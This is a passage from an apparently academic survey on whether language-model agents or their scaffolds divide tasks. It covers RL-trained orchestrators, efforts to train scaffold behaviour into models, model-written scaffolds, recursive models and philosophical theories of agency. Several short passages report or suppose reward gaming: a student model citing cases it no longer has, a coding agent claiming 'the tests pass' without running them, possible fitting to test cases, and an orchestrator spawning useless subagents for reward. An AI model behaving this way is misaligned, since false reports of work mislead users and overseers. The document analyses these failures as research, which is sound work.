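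The prompts in E³-Orch also instruct the orchestrator to use as few subtasks as possible, to prefer parallel work and to choose the cheapest executor that is good enough. E³-Orch ran between 17% and 40% of its executor calls in parallel, while the comparison systems ran none. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the orchestrator learned to recognise independent subtasks. That may be right, but an untrained model would probably also plan some parallel work if prompted to.

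The designers even decide how the executors are described to the orchestrator. It receives labels with rankings for ability and cost instead of the executors' real names. As training went on, it sent more mathematics to the executor labelled weaker and more household tasks to the one labelled stronger. In the example configuration that Liu and colleagues print, both labels refer to the same Qwen model, and apart from the rankings, the only listed difference is how much context each can take.

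The designers' choices make some ways of dividing a task more successful than others, but the model, not the designers, has to find subgoals that work for the task it is given. Xu and colleagues chose the trades of Logger, Miner and Smith, but they didn't decide when the Miner should take over. Moonshot didn't specify how to divide any particular search.

### Does the ability carry over to another scaffold?

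A model trained in one scaffold might learn habits that only work there. It could rely on a particular tool, or on having its earlier reasoning kept in the context, and divide tasks badly when either changes.

Moonshot had a problem of this kind with length limits. Models trained under a strict token budget often kept cutting their reasoning short when given a larger one. A budget is a stopping rule set outside the model, so these models had in effect adapted to a feature of their training setup. Moonshot addressed this by alternating between training phases with and without the budget. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, this shortened answers by 25% to 30% with little loss in performance.

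When Liu and colleagues added a third, larger executor without retraining the orchestrator, E³-Orch's score rose from 70.2 to 73.3 on ALFWorld and from 20.5 to 23.1 on GAIA. MasRouter's score fell from 63.1 to 52.0 on ALFWorld and from 15.1 to 8.5 on GAIA. E³-Orch's improvement may be partly because its prompt describes the available executors, so adding one only requires changing the text. The result shows that the trained ability isn't tied to particular executors. However, the rounds of milestones and plans stayed the same, so it doesn't show what the orchestrator would do in a scaffold without them.

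Xu and colleagues kept the trained actions of their Minecraft agents but replaced the bidding with other ways of deciding which agent acts. The average reward dropped from 41.5 to 25.4 with the best alternative, and to 23.8 when the agents took turns. The agents may have come to depend on the bidding, or bidding may be a better way to allocate turns, in which case any agents would do worse without it.

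In another experiment, agents that took turns from the start of training reached only about 15, while the agents trained with bidding scored 23.8 when they had to take turns. Some of what the agents learned with bidding evidently carried over. The comparison is rough, since the 15 is a training score and the 23.8 comes from the 32 test worlds.

Sometimes the obstacle is purely technical. Moonshot tested K2.5 on a set of command-line tasks with thinking mode off, because the way the model manages context in that mode doesn't work with Terminus-2, the benchmark's default scaffold. Whatever the model had learned about planning in thinking mode was therefore unavailable in those tests.

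Scores for commercial models are hard to use as evidence because it's rarely clear which scaffolds the models trained in. Zhang notes that the public documents on Codex and Claude Code describe how those products run several agents, but don't disclose whether the models were trained with RL to coordinate them. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in OpenCode, for example, could mean that the model was unfamiliar with the scaffold or that OpenCode is poorly suited to long-context problems.

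To test directly whether training fits a model to its scaffold, researchers could train two copies of a model in different scaffolds and run each copy in both. If each copy did best in the scaffold it had trained in, training had fitted the model to its scaffold. If both did best in the same scaffold, that scaffold would be better regardless of which one a copy had trained in.

### Authorship, dependence and portability after training

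Reinforcement learning gives us more reason to credit the model with its subgoals. An early ReAct agent could copy a sentence about lettuce from an example in its prompt and change the noun, whereas an agent trained on outcomes learns from its own attempts at dividing the task. There is less reason to credit ParaAgent, which is first trained to copy the plans of five other agents and then rewarded for agreeing with a graph labelled by four language models. In all these systems, the model writes the plan, but people or other models set the standard for which of its earlier plans training would reinforce.

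After reinforcement learning, an agent's behavior depends partly on the prompts used in training, and ordinary ablations of its current prompt can't detect this. If a trained orchestrator keeps working in parallel after someone deletes "prefer parallelism" from its prompt, the instruction may still have been important, because it could have led to the parallel plans that training then reinforced. To find out, researchers would have to train the model again without the instruction, much as Liu and colleagues did with milestones and the reward for low cost.

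When a model learns to divide tasks through reinforcement learning, more of that ability is in its weights and carries over to other scaffolds. The model still needs a scaffold with suitable tools, since training can't give it a shell or a file system. If K2.5 runs in a scaffold that can't create subagents, it can still plan how to divide work among them, but it has to do all the work itself.

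## Can the scaffold's share be trained into the model?

Training can't give a model access to a shell, but much of what a scaffold does requires no outside tool. For example, the scaffold may keep a list of what the agent has tried, go back a step after a mistake, or call the model several times and combine the answers. A developer could record runs of such a scaffold and train the model to do the same things without it, which is called internalisation. If this always worked, the scaffold's role in dividing a task would be temporary.

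In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) found that training the scaffold's share into the model often fails when the model stays the same size, and they offer a mathematical explanation.

### A student that imitates a search

In these experiments, a model running inside a search scaffold is the teacher. Each run produces a trace of the model's proposals, the scaffold's decisions about them and the result. A second model, the student, learns to predict these traces token by token. It then has to solve new problems without the scaffold, writing out the search as it goes.

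Gai and colleagues trained very small models, with about 0.68 million parameters, from scratch on two tasks. The first was to write a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, closing every bracket correctly. The second was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a 5 × 5 grid with up to three walls.

One scaffold searches by backtracking. The model proposes a step, and a verifier estimates the model's chance of finishing successfully before and after it. If *V*(*s*) is the chance at position *s* and *V*(*s*, *a*) is the chance after step *a*, the scaffold takes the step back with probability

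max(ε, 1 − *V*(*s*, *a*) / *V*(*s*)),

where ε is a fixed minimum. It would undo a step that cuts the chance from 0.8 to 0.4 about half the time.

The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, runs A\* search, a standard method. It keeps a queue of positions and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest total of moves so far plus distance from box to target. The model is used only to pick the two most promising moves from each position.

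The A\* teacher solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a second set that tended to need longer solutions. Students that learned only from traces did worse than the original model did without a scaffold. Other students, which started from the original model and learned from a mix of traces and correct solutions, ended up close to the original model's level, well below the teacher. Longer training and twenty times as many traces made little difference, so a shortage of data probably wasn't the problem.

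### Three changes that narrowed the gap

The first change was to make the student larger. Gai and colleagues tried twelve sizes, from 0.1 to 11.5 million parameters. With the backtracking scaffold, the largest students outperformed the teacher on Sokoban. With A\* search, the students still trailed the teacher, but the gap fell from 65 percentage points to 13. These figures use the best of several runs at each size, so they slightly overstate the students' performance.

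They also tried a simpler scaffold on the bracket task. When a verifier detected a mistake, the program deleted the last four tokens and the model tried again. On familiar strings, the original model already reached 94.7% alone, compared with about 97% for the student and 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier. On strings with an unfamiliar mix of brackets, the original model reached 65%, the best student trained on the teacher's traces 68%, and the teacher 87%.

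That is fairly weak evidence that models can absorb simple scaffolds, especially as this student still relied on ordinary code to backtrack. It had learned when to backtrack and wrote a marker at that point, but the code then deleted the four tokens.

The last change was a longer chain of thought, meaning more written working before the answer. Gai and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment, where a model of about 2.5 million parameters had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. They trained versions of the model to write only the first few steps of the working, most of them, or all 20. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each step and used a perfect checker to find a correct one.

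Models that wrote only a few steps did far worse without the scaffold than with it. Accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps, and from 19 steps on the model alone matched the scaffold. But the model was trained on correct worked steps, not on the scaffold's traces. The experiment shows that a model can do without the scaffold if it writes out nearly the whole computation, which is a little different from training the scaffold's share into the model.

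### Finding a path through a graph

Gai and colleagues argue that a same-size student may fail because one pass through its network is too short for the computation. They prove a version of this for graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows.

In a graph with four points, arrows run from A to B, A to D, and B to C. The task is to determine whether there is a path from A to C. The model answers only questions about single arrows, such as "Is there an arrow from A to B?" The scaffold starts a list of visited points with A on it. It queries the model about every arrow that might leave A, gets two positive answers, and adds B and D. It then queries the model about arrows from B and D to points not yet on the list, and adds C. A path exists because C is the target.

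This procedure, called breadth-first search, uses at most *N*² questions and a few lists of *N* entries for a graph with *N* points. Without this help, the student receives the whole graph at once and has to determine whether there is a path.

The proof uses complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. Looking up one arrow is in AC⁰. TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can't compute anything outside TC⁰ in a single pass.

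The third class, NL, contains problems that a machine can solve with very little memory, roughly enough to remember a few positions in the input, if it always guesses the right next move. Finding a path through a graph is one of the hardest problems in NL, so if TC⁰ circuits could do it for every graph, they could solve every other problem in NL. Most researchers in the field believe TC⁰ circuits can't, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no student of this kind can solve the problem for every graph. The scaffold can, because it runs as many rounds as the graph requires.

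A short chain of thought doesn't rescue the student. Suppose it may write *c* log₂ *n* tokens, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is any constant. With *k* possible tokens, the number of different texts it could write is

*k*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *k*),

which grows slowly enough for a circuit to check every one of them at the same time. This adds only two layers, so the student remains within TC⁰. If the chain of thought grew in proportion to *n*, the number of possible texts would be exponential and the proof would fail.

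The theorem therefore does not cover models that reason at length. A graph with 1,000 points has a million possible arrows, and log₂ of a million is about 20. With *c* = 1, the theorem would cover a student that writes 20 tokens, but current reasoning models often write thousands.

The theorem also concerns whether a model can carry out a procedure, not whether it knows one. A model might describe breadth-first search perfectly in a few lines but lack the capacity to run it in a single pass. In an ordinary agent loop, the same model could keep the list of visited points in its own notes and choose each question itself. The theorem is therefore a good reason to give a model repeated calls or long outputs, but it doesn't show that the scaffold has to do the planning. People wrote the search in this example, as they wrote the planning code for Battleship.

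### The same gap in competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues then tested the language model Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics, with its thinking mode off. Their scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. The first calls each attempt the problem, and every later call reads a few solutions and writes a new one. The largest tree has 85 calls, with 64 first attempts followed by rounds of 16, 4 and 1 calls to combine them.

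With those 85 calls, the scaffold solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. Student models of the same size, trained on transcripts of successful runs, levelled off at about 36%. They recovered most of the benefit of small trees, but their accuracy collapsed when they imitated the deepest ones. Training more of the same model's parameters added only 2.2 points. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter one closed the gap.

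The last result is hard to interpret because a larger model is usually better at mathematics to begin with, so it could outperform a smaller model that uses the scaffold without having learned to do what the scaffold does. The scaffold also doesn't divide problems into parts. Every call produces a solution to the whole problem, so the experiment is more about combining attempts than choosing subgoals.

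None of these students was trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which might have worked better. A student that imitates traces has to reproduce the scaffold's search, including its dead ends, while one rewarded for correct answers is free to find a shorter route. The theorem's limit applies however the student is trained, but RL can teach a model to reason at greater length, and the theorem doesn't cover long reasoning.

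A scaffold can help even after RL. Gai and colleagues cite QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by RL to write proofs. Its own scaffold raised its score on one set of proofs from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. Gai and colleagues didn't train a student to work without a scaffold in this case. The only tree that clearly helped QED-Nano in their tests produced traces of about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window.

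### A scaffold that a same-size model absorbed

*Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports a more successful case. Its scaffold makes two calls to Qwen3-8B, one to write a plan for a mathematics problem and one to solve the problem using the plan. Before any training, the scaffold raised the average score on four sets of competition problems from 25.6% to 43.5%.

The student in this study writes its own solution without a plan. A frozen copy of the original model, with a plan in its context, then reads that solution and assigns probabilities to the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the frozen copy's, so the student learns from corrections to its own text instead of imitating the scaffold's traces.

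After training, the student solved 69.5% of the problems alone and 69.1% inside the scaffold. A problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The scaffold no longer helped, as one would expect if the model had learned to plan without it. But eight attempts also leave a scaffold less room to help, so the result isn't conclusive.

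It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the scaffold. During training, the planner saw the correct solution, so its plans contained more than the model could have worked out alone. Ordinary RL with GRPO reached 66.6%, only about three points lower. Zhao and colleagues report each method's best score during training.

The two studies are compatible. A plan followed by a solution fits easily into a single response, while a search with dozens of calls may not. Gai and colleagues' same-size students came closest to their teachers when the scaffold was simple or made few calls.

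Zhao and colleagues also trained a student model to classify legal cases and chemical reactions without a scaffold that looks up similar past cases, but the result was less reassuring. By the end of training, the student cited a specific past case in at least 90% of the answers they sampled, although its prompt no longer contained any. A language model checked for these citations, but not whether the cases were real. The student had learned to make comparisons with similar cases without keeping the library that made them useful. A coding agent could fail in the same way by learning to write "the tests pass" without running any tests.

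### When another model writes the scaffold

Developers can also have a model write the scaffold, instead of moving the scaffold's work into the model. In SIA, the system by Hebbar and colleagues mentioned in the first section, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes and revises the scaffold for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Claude can also choose to train gpt-oss-120b's weights by RL, and it picks the training method. People supply the task description and the program that scores the results.

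SIA was tested on three tasks: sorting Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges, writing a fast program for a graphics chip, and removing noise from measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | First scaffold | Best revised scaffold | Revised scaffold and trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Graphics program (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
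| Gene measurements (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Revising the scaffold accounted for most of the improvement on two tasks and very little on the graphics program. Claude always revised the scaffold first and trained the weights once progress stalled, so the table doesn't show what training would have achieved if it had come first. On the legal task, the RL stage ran each candidate program on the test cases, according to Hebbar and colleagues, so some of the final 20 points may come from fitting the test.

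Most of Claude's revisions left the division of the task unchanged. They added tools, retries and better code for reading gpt-oss's output, which let the agent act but didn't specify its subgoals. On the legal task, however, Claude divided the work itself by building a pipeline in which gpt-oss proposes likely charges and a conventional statistical classifier reorders them.

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives the model knowledge that no change to the scaffold can provide, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. After training, gpt-oss added a step that rounds the gene measurements to non-negative whole numbers. None of the scaffolds Claude wrote had included this step, though one easily could have, since it takes only two lines of code.

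In both SIA and the Meta-Harness search discussed earlier, one model writes the scaffold and another works inside it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a single 8-billion-parameter model that does both jobs, and reports results comparable to those of Meta-Harness on text classification.

### Programs written during the task

Recursive language models go further still, because the model writes part of the program while working on the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced a version in which the scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the context. The model receives only a short description of the text, including its length, and then writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces.

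Suppose a user supplies 5,000 bug reports and wants to know how many concern the export function. The model might write:

```
count = 0
for report in split(bug_reports):
    answer = ask_model("Is this about exporting? " + report)
    if answer == "yes":
        count = count + 1
```

The Python session runs the loop and returns a shortened version of anything the code prints. The model can then change its approach or give an answer. This short program can start 5,000 model calls, which would be impractical if the model had to write each assignment separately.

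Keeping the text outside the context and having GPT-5 write code that calls the smaller GPT-5-mini raised the score from 0.1 to 58.0 on a task that requires comparing many pairs of entries. Much of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the context, since a version that couldn't call other models still scored 43.9. On a task that requires labelling nearly every line, GPT-5 scored 44 alone, 36 with the text outside its context but no calls to other models, and 56 with those calls, so the improvement on that task seems to have come from dividing the work.

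People still contributed to that division through the system prompt, which suggests looking at the text, choosing how to split it, asking a model about each piece and combining the answers. The prompt also includes sample programs, one of which splits the text into ten parts. When Zhang and colleagues varied these examples, GPT-5's first attempt at dividing the task changed, and so did its score. Examples helped even when unrelated to the task.

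Another experiment tested advice about decomposition with and without the scaffold. GPT-5.2 worked on long problems made up of smaller ones that depend on each other. The advice was to list the steps and their dependencies, solve all the steps that are ready, and check each answer before using it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 in the recursive scaffold | 50.6% | 65.6% |

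The advice lowered the score by 10 points without the scaffold and raised it by 15 points with it. The wording differed slightly between the two cases, because a model working alone can't delegate steps, but the effects of model and scaffold were clearly not additive. GPT-5.2 could apparently use a good way to divide the work only when it had somewhere to store the intermediate answers.

Results differed widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. On mathematics, the scaffold without advice cut the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and the best result (37.0%) came from advice without the scaffold. A model that is free to write its own program won't necessarily write a good one. The advice also tells the model to copy each step's question word for word from the problem, so for many of these problems, the person who wrote the problem had already done much of the decomposition.

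Other designs contain less human guidance. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model opens a subproblem by writing a marker followed by the subproblem's text. The surrounding procedure pauses the current context, starts a new one containing only the subproblem, and then adds the answer to the original context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement. The procedure doesn't specify what the subproblems should be or when to open one, so those choices have to come from the model or its prompt.

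### Who divides the task if a model wrote the program?

A program that a model writes during a task is a plan that a computer can run. The model writes the subgoals, just as it would in a written list, but the computer carries out the steps exactly as written, while agents often depart from plans they receive only as text.

In SIA, whether the model divides the task depends on which model one means. Claude wrote the pipeline for criminal charges, but gpt-oss works inside it and can't change it during a run. For gpt-oss, the pipeline is as fixed as the phases of Agentless, which people wrote. Once Claude has saved the program, the pipeline no longer needs Claude, and a developer could run a third model inside it.

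In the recursive scaffold, the program depends on both the model and the prompt. Given the same initial instructions as GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder tried to make a separate call for almost everything, sometimes thousands for a simple task, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to its prompt. The examples in the prompt also changed how GPT-5 divided the work.

Training can also transfer the ability to write such programs from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 runs by the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. The small model's scores in the recursive scaffold rose by a median of 28.3% on four tasks unrelated to those used in training. The Python session still stored the text and ran the loops, so the small model learned to write code that divides the task but didn't have to carry out the division in its own network. The theorem about graphs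 doesn't rule this out, because a model can write a search program that it couldn't run in a single pass.

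## Do theories of mind and action favour the model, the scaffold or the whole system?

After training, Qwen3-8B could write a program that divides a long task, but it needed a Python session to store the text and run the loops. More experiments wouldn't fully settle whether the model chose the steps alone or together with the session, because the answer depends partly on what choosing is. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases involving people, and some now apply their theories to language-model agents.

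The user sets a goal, such as a working export function, and some part of the agent chooses how to reach it. Most of the theories below attribute that choice to the whole system, for different reasons. One divides it between the model and the scaffold, and another implies that neither chooses anything in the full sense. None attributes the choice to the scaffold alone, except where code fixes the steps.

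### The line between model and runtime

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares language-model agents with brains. In a brain, the parts that predict what will happen are densely connected to the parts that choose actions, store memories and correct mistakes. A language-model agent has a learned core (the model) and an engineered runtime (roughly the scaffold), which exchange only text in a format the runtime can read. The paper calls this boundary the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body, but does not claim that models have minds.

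According to the paper, the core can divide a task because it learned from text that people produced while solving problems. A repair guide shows which steps come first, so a model trained on such guides doesn't have to learn by trial and error to find a fault before fixing it. The runtime determines which tools exist, what counts as success, when to halt, how to recover from errors and what the agent remembers.

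This division of labour is a problem because it splits task decomposition itself. Dividing a task includes judging when a part is done and replacing a subgoal that has failed, and the paper assigns much of that work to the runtime. This fits BabyAGI, whose code marked every task complete, but not Codex, where a run normally ends when the model stops calling tools, and where the model can read a failed test and change its approach.

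The paper also claims that training is "orthogonal to the cut", meaning that even a model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) remains on one side of an interface if an external program holds the rules for memory, retries and stopping. This is right as a description of the architecture. After training, Kimi K2.5's orchestrator still had to request subagents through tool calls, and a program still had to create them.

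But training can move a decision from the scaffold to the model without moving the interface between them. ParaAgent learned to judge whether it had enough evidence, which a separate critic had done in its example runs, and Moonshot's models often kept to a tight token budget after receiving a larger one. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* later says much the same, that RL on tool use can weaken the "effective cut" as stopping and recovery become learned habits. So its claim about training is true of the interface but false, or at least misleading, about whether the model or the scaffold makes the decisions, which determines who chooses the means.

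According to the paper, AI companies will probably increasingly sell models as finished agents, with the scaffold built in. The interface would still exist inside the product, but outside researchers would find it harder to tell which decisions the company had trained into the model and which it had written in code.

### A task list as Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that some thinking happens outside the head, whereas comparing an agent with a brain assumes that thinking happens inside it. One of the paper's examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the rotation takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant performed the same rotation,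 most people would call it part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that the rotation on the screen is part of it too. Clark calls this reasoning the Parity Principle in *Memento's Revenge*.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

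"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it's relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he consciously endorsed the information in the past. The paper treats the last feature as debatable.

The feature list from Anthropic's long-running coding agent does fairly well on this test. Every session begins by reading the file, which is easy to open, and the agent takes the listed features as given. Conscious endorsement is the difficult condition, because an earlier session wrote the list but nobody knows whether a model consciously endorses anything. The later session can't remember writing it, but that matters less, since Otto may not remember making an entry either. An AGENTS.md file that the user wrote fails this condition more clearly.

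The agents that Oota and colleagues studied often departed from plans they received only as text. Clark and Chalmers say that a personal organiser counts less clearly as part of someone's beliefs if they often act without consulting it. An agent that reads its plan and then does something else raises a similar doubt about whether the plan is part of its mind. Under this theory, whether a task list counts as part of an agent's mind therefore depends on how that agent uses it.

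The address in Otto's notebook is a belief, whereas a subgoal is the result of a choice. Brie Gertler separates two parts of the extended-mind argument, one about processing outside the brain and the other about beliefs outside it. A stored list of subgoals resembles Otto's address, so it shows at most that part of the agent's plan is on a disk. Showing that the scaffold helps choose the plan would require the argument about processing.

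In the recursive method tested by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, ordinary code determined which subproblem to solve first. If the model had determined that order in its own reasoning, most people would have called it planning. By the Parity Principle, the code's scheduling is planning too. This method supports crediting the whole system more strongly than any stored list does, because the code determines part of the order instead of just preserving it.

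### Is the scaffold a part or only a connection?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think this kind of argument goes wrong at the start. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they mock it by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer they attribute to Clark is that the pencil was coupled to a mathematician. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they identify two mistakes, which are treating something connected to a process as part of it and neglecting what makes a process cognitive.

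The objection is convincing for much of a scaffold. A test failure returned by a shell may change the agent's next subgoal, but that doesn't make the shell a planner, just as a thermometer can change a doctor's diagnosis without taking part in the reasoning.

Clark replies that nobody claims the notebook thinks by itself. A single neuron doesn't either, but it can still be part of a system that thinks. This answers the joke about the pencil but doesn't explain how to distinguish a part of a system from something that is only connected to it. Adams and Aizawa think the conditions about access and trust describe a particular kind of coupling.

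Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher take an intermediate position in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind rests on a fallacy, but say that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its use of meaningful symbols. One way to apply this to an agent is to see how it responds when an entry turns out to be wrong. A coding agent that strikes out "correct the loop" after finding that the loop is already correct treats its list as something it can get wrong. Nothing in BabyAGI's code would have led it to check the temperature range it had invented.

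Fred Adams and Aizawa have their own test, based on the claim that thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas marks on paper mean something only by convention. Clark objects that a person can reason by picturing a Venn diagram, whose meaning is conventional. He also notes that Adams and Aizawa concede it is unclear how far every part of a cognitive process needs meaning of its own.

Adams and Aizawa's test would apparently rule out the model along with the notebook, so it would be hard to use for anyone who wants to credit the model but exclude the scaffold. The words a model writes, like those in the notebook, seem to get their meaning from human convention, and Clark quotes Adams and Aizawa as saying that meaning which doesn't depend on convention seems to occur only in brains.

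Keith Butler, another critic whom Clark answers, proposes control as the test of what belongs to the mind. He argues that Otto's notebook may influence what Otto does, but Otto's brain has the final say. Clark replies that applying this test inside the head might shrink the mind to the frontal lobes, or to nothing if no part has the final say. In an agent, the scaffold sometimes has the final say. Agentless's code selects which patch to submit, so under Butler's test that decision would belong to the code.

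RL can strengthen the case for the whole system. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a brain develops around aids that are reliably present while it learns, as children's brains do around language. Minecraft agents that learned their trades while bidding for turns did worse when Xu and colleagues removed the bidding, which may be a similar dependence. But Clark says that a resource's present role matters more than its history, so training counts only if it changes how the agent uses the scaffold now. If training teaches a model to work without a list, the list loses its role and more of the credit goes to the model.

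### Which part keeps the commitment?

Otto's notebook stores facts, but a plan also commits whoever has it to doing something. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of action on this idea in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On Bratman's account, plans begin incomplete and people fill in the means as they go, while their earlier commitments limit their later choices. Someone who decides on Monday to fly to Madrid on Friday doesn't usually reopen the question every morning. They still have to work out how to reach the airport, and they can't plan lunch with a friend at home that day.

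Suppose a coding agent finds that the export file closes too early. It plans to fix that and then check the PDF export for the same fault, but the scaffold clears the context before the agent starts.

The weights don't record this plan, because the run hasn't changed them. Perrier and Bennett (2025) make the general point in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that a model doesn't recall its earlier commitments unless someone puts them back into its context. If the scaffold saved the plan to a file and loads it into the next call, the agent can continue. Otherwise, it will probably start by reproducing the missing row again.

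A plan is a commitment in Bratman's sense only if it limits the agent's choices, which a plan in an unopened file doesn't do. The scaffold has to load the plan, and the plan has to influence what the model does next. Mehta and Datta's tests suggest that the agent also needs a record of its progress. On this account, the commitment belongs to the whole system.

A scaffold can arguably make an agent stick to a plan without the agent being committed to it, just as a passenger on a non-stop train stays on the route without deciding to. Bratman's planner can reconsider a plan, and does so when there is a good enough reason. Code that enforces a plan supplies the persistence but not necessarily the judgement about when to give the plan up. If the plan is to fix a loop that turns out to be correct, strict enforcement may keep the agent working on it anyway. The best candidate for a commitment is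 therefore a plan that the scaffold preserves and the model can revise.

RL can improve this arrangement by teaching a model to write useful progress notes, finish what it starts or abandon a subgoal when the evidence changes. These habits survive a cleared context because they are in the weights. What the agent learned about this particular export file is not in the weights unless developers later train the model on that run. Training therefore changes how well the agent keeps its commitments, but most individual commitments still need to be stored outside the model.

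### Which system is easiest to predict?

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance avoids the question of where a plan is stored. It predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that the system has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his view that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They add that, for Dennett, the assumption has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, a requirement meant to exclude thermometers.

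It also seems to exclude much of BabyAGI. An observer who assumed that BabyAGI wanted a weather report would expect it to stop once it had one, but the code shows that it keeps going until it reaches a cap. Agentless is a mixed case. The code is enough to predict that repair will follow localisation, but thinking of the model as looking for the bug helps predict which files it will pick.

When a current coding agent runs in a bare loop, reading the scaffold's code reveals almost nothing about the agent's next step. It is much more useful to assume that the agent wants the export to work and now believes the loop in the export code is sound, which suggests that it will look elsewhere for the fault. This prediction also depends on what the agent has read and which tools it has, so the system that the intentional stance predicts best is usually the model together with its context and tools.

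The intentional stance's main weakness for locating task decomposition is that it leaves out what happens inside the system. In Jung and Son's Battleship games, gpt-5-mini, which had no hand-written planning code, won only slightly more often than a program that did. An opponent could treat both as players trying to sink ships. The stance can show that a system behaves as if it chooses means to an end, but it can't always show which part does the choosing.

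Reinforcement learning can strengthen the case for locating task decomposition in the model if it produces habits that carry over to many scaffolds, because we could then predict the model's choices without knowing much about its surroundings. It can also make the obvious prediction wrong. An orchestrator given extra reward for creating subagents might create useless ones, which we wouldn't predict if we assumed its only goal was to answer the user's question.

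### Plans that the agent stores as sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider theories that concern a system's internal workings. They define a language agent as a system that combines a language model with a surrounding program and files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. They compare the model to the cerebral cortex because it does most of the cognitive processing. The program determines how the model uses each file, and therefore whether a sentence functions as a belief, a desire or a plan.

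Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing record of what it has observed. The program retrieves the important memories and gives them to GPT-3.5, which writes a plan for the next day and can revise it as things happen. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers.

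Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. Some theories require only the right dispositions to act, and the party planner acted in ways likely to bring about a party. Others, such as Jerry Fodor's, require internal representations that have meaning and cause behaviour. A sentence in the memory file seems to meet that requirement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a theory tied closely to how the human mind works might imply otherwise.

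If they are right, the whole agent chooses the means. The model wrote the plan for the party, and it counted as a plan because the program fed it back to the model at the right time.

This argument is weaker for agents whose plans have little effect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list AutoGPT and BabyAGI as possible language agents, but warn that differences between designs may matter. They matter here because AutoGPT's program displays the plan but acts only on the command. A sentence under the heading "plan" guides the agent only if the model follows it on a later call, and earlier experiments showed that models don't always do so. Applying Fodor's theory would therefore require checking each agent separately.

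Suppose RL taught a model to carry out the same steps without writing them down. The verdict under a theory based on dispositions would not change, because the agent would still act the same way. Under a theory based on representations, the plan would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in internal activity like the signals for the next task that Sen Sharma and colleagues identified. The agent would still choose the means, but more of the choice would happen inside the model.

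### Is there one agent to credit?

All these theories assume that there is an identifiable agent, an assumption Perrier and Bennett question. They argue that observers must first be able to tell an agent from its surroundings, follow it over time, recognise it in a new run and describe it without contradiction. Language models make all of this difficult. They keep no state between calls, and they receive information about the world only as tokens. The same prompt can lead to different outputs, and small changes in wording can change their behaviour.

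Perrier and Bennett say that adding memory doesn't remove the problem, because the model processes a memory as just more context. When two agents share a model and part of a memory store, it is also unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system.

In Anthropic's long-running coding agent, who chose a subgoal depends on how we count agents. Suppose the initializer writes a list of 200 features and a later session builds the 57th. If the weights define the agent, the same agent chose the feature and built it, but if each context defines a separate agent, the builder took an assignment from another agent. Even a complete log of which session wrote each word wouldn't show which way of counting is correct.

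Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that none of this matters as long as the system works, and that people and companies vary over time too. They reply that a person persists however others describe them and the law holds a company together, but a language-model agent has no comparably stable basis.

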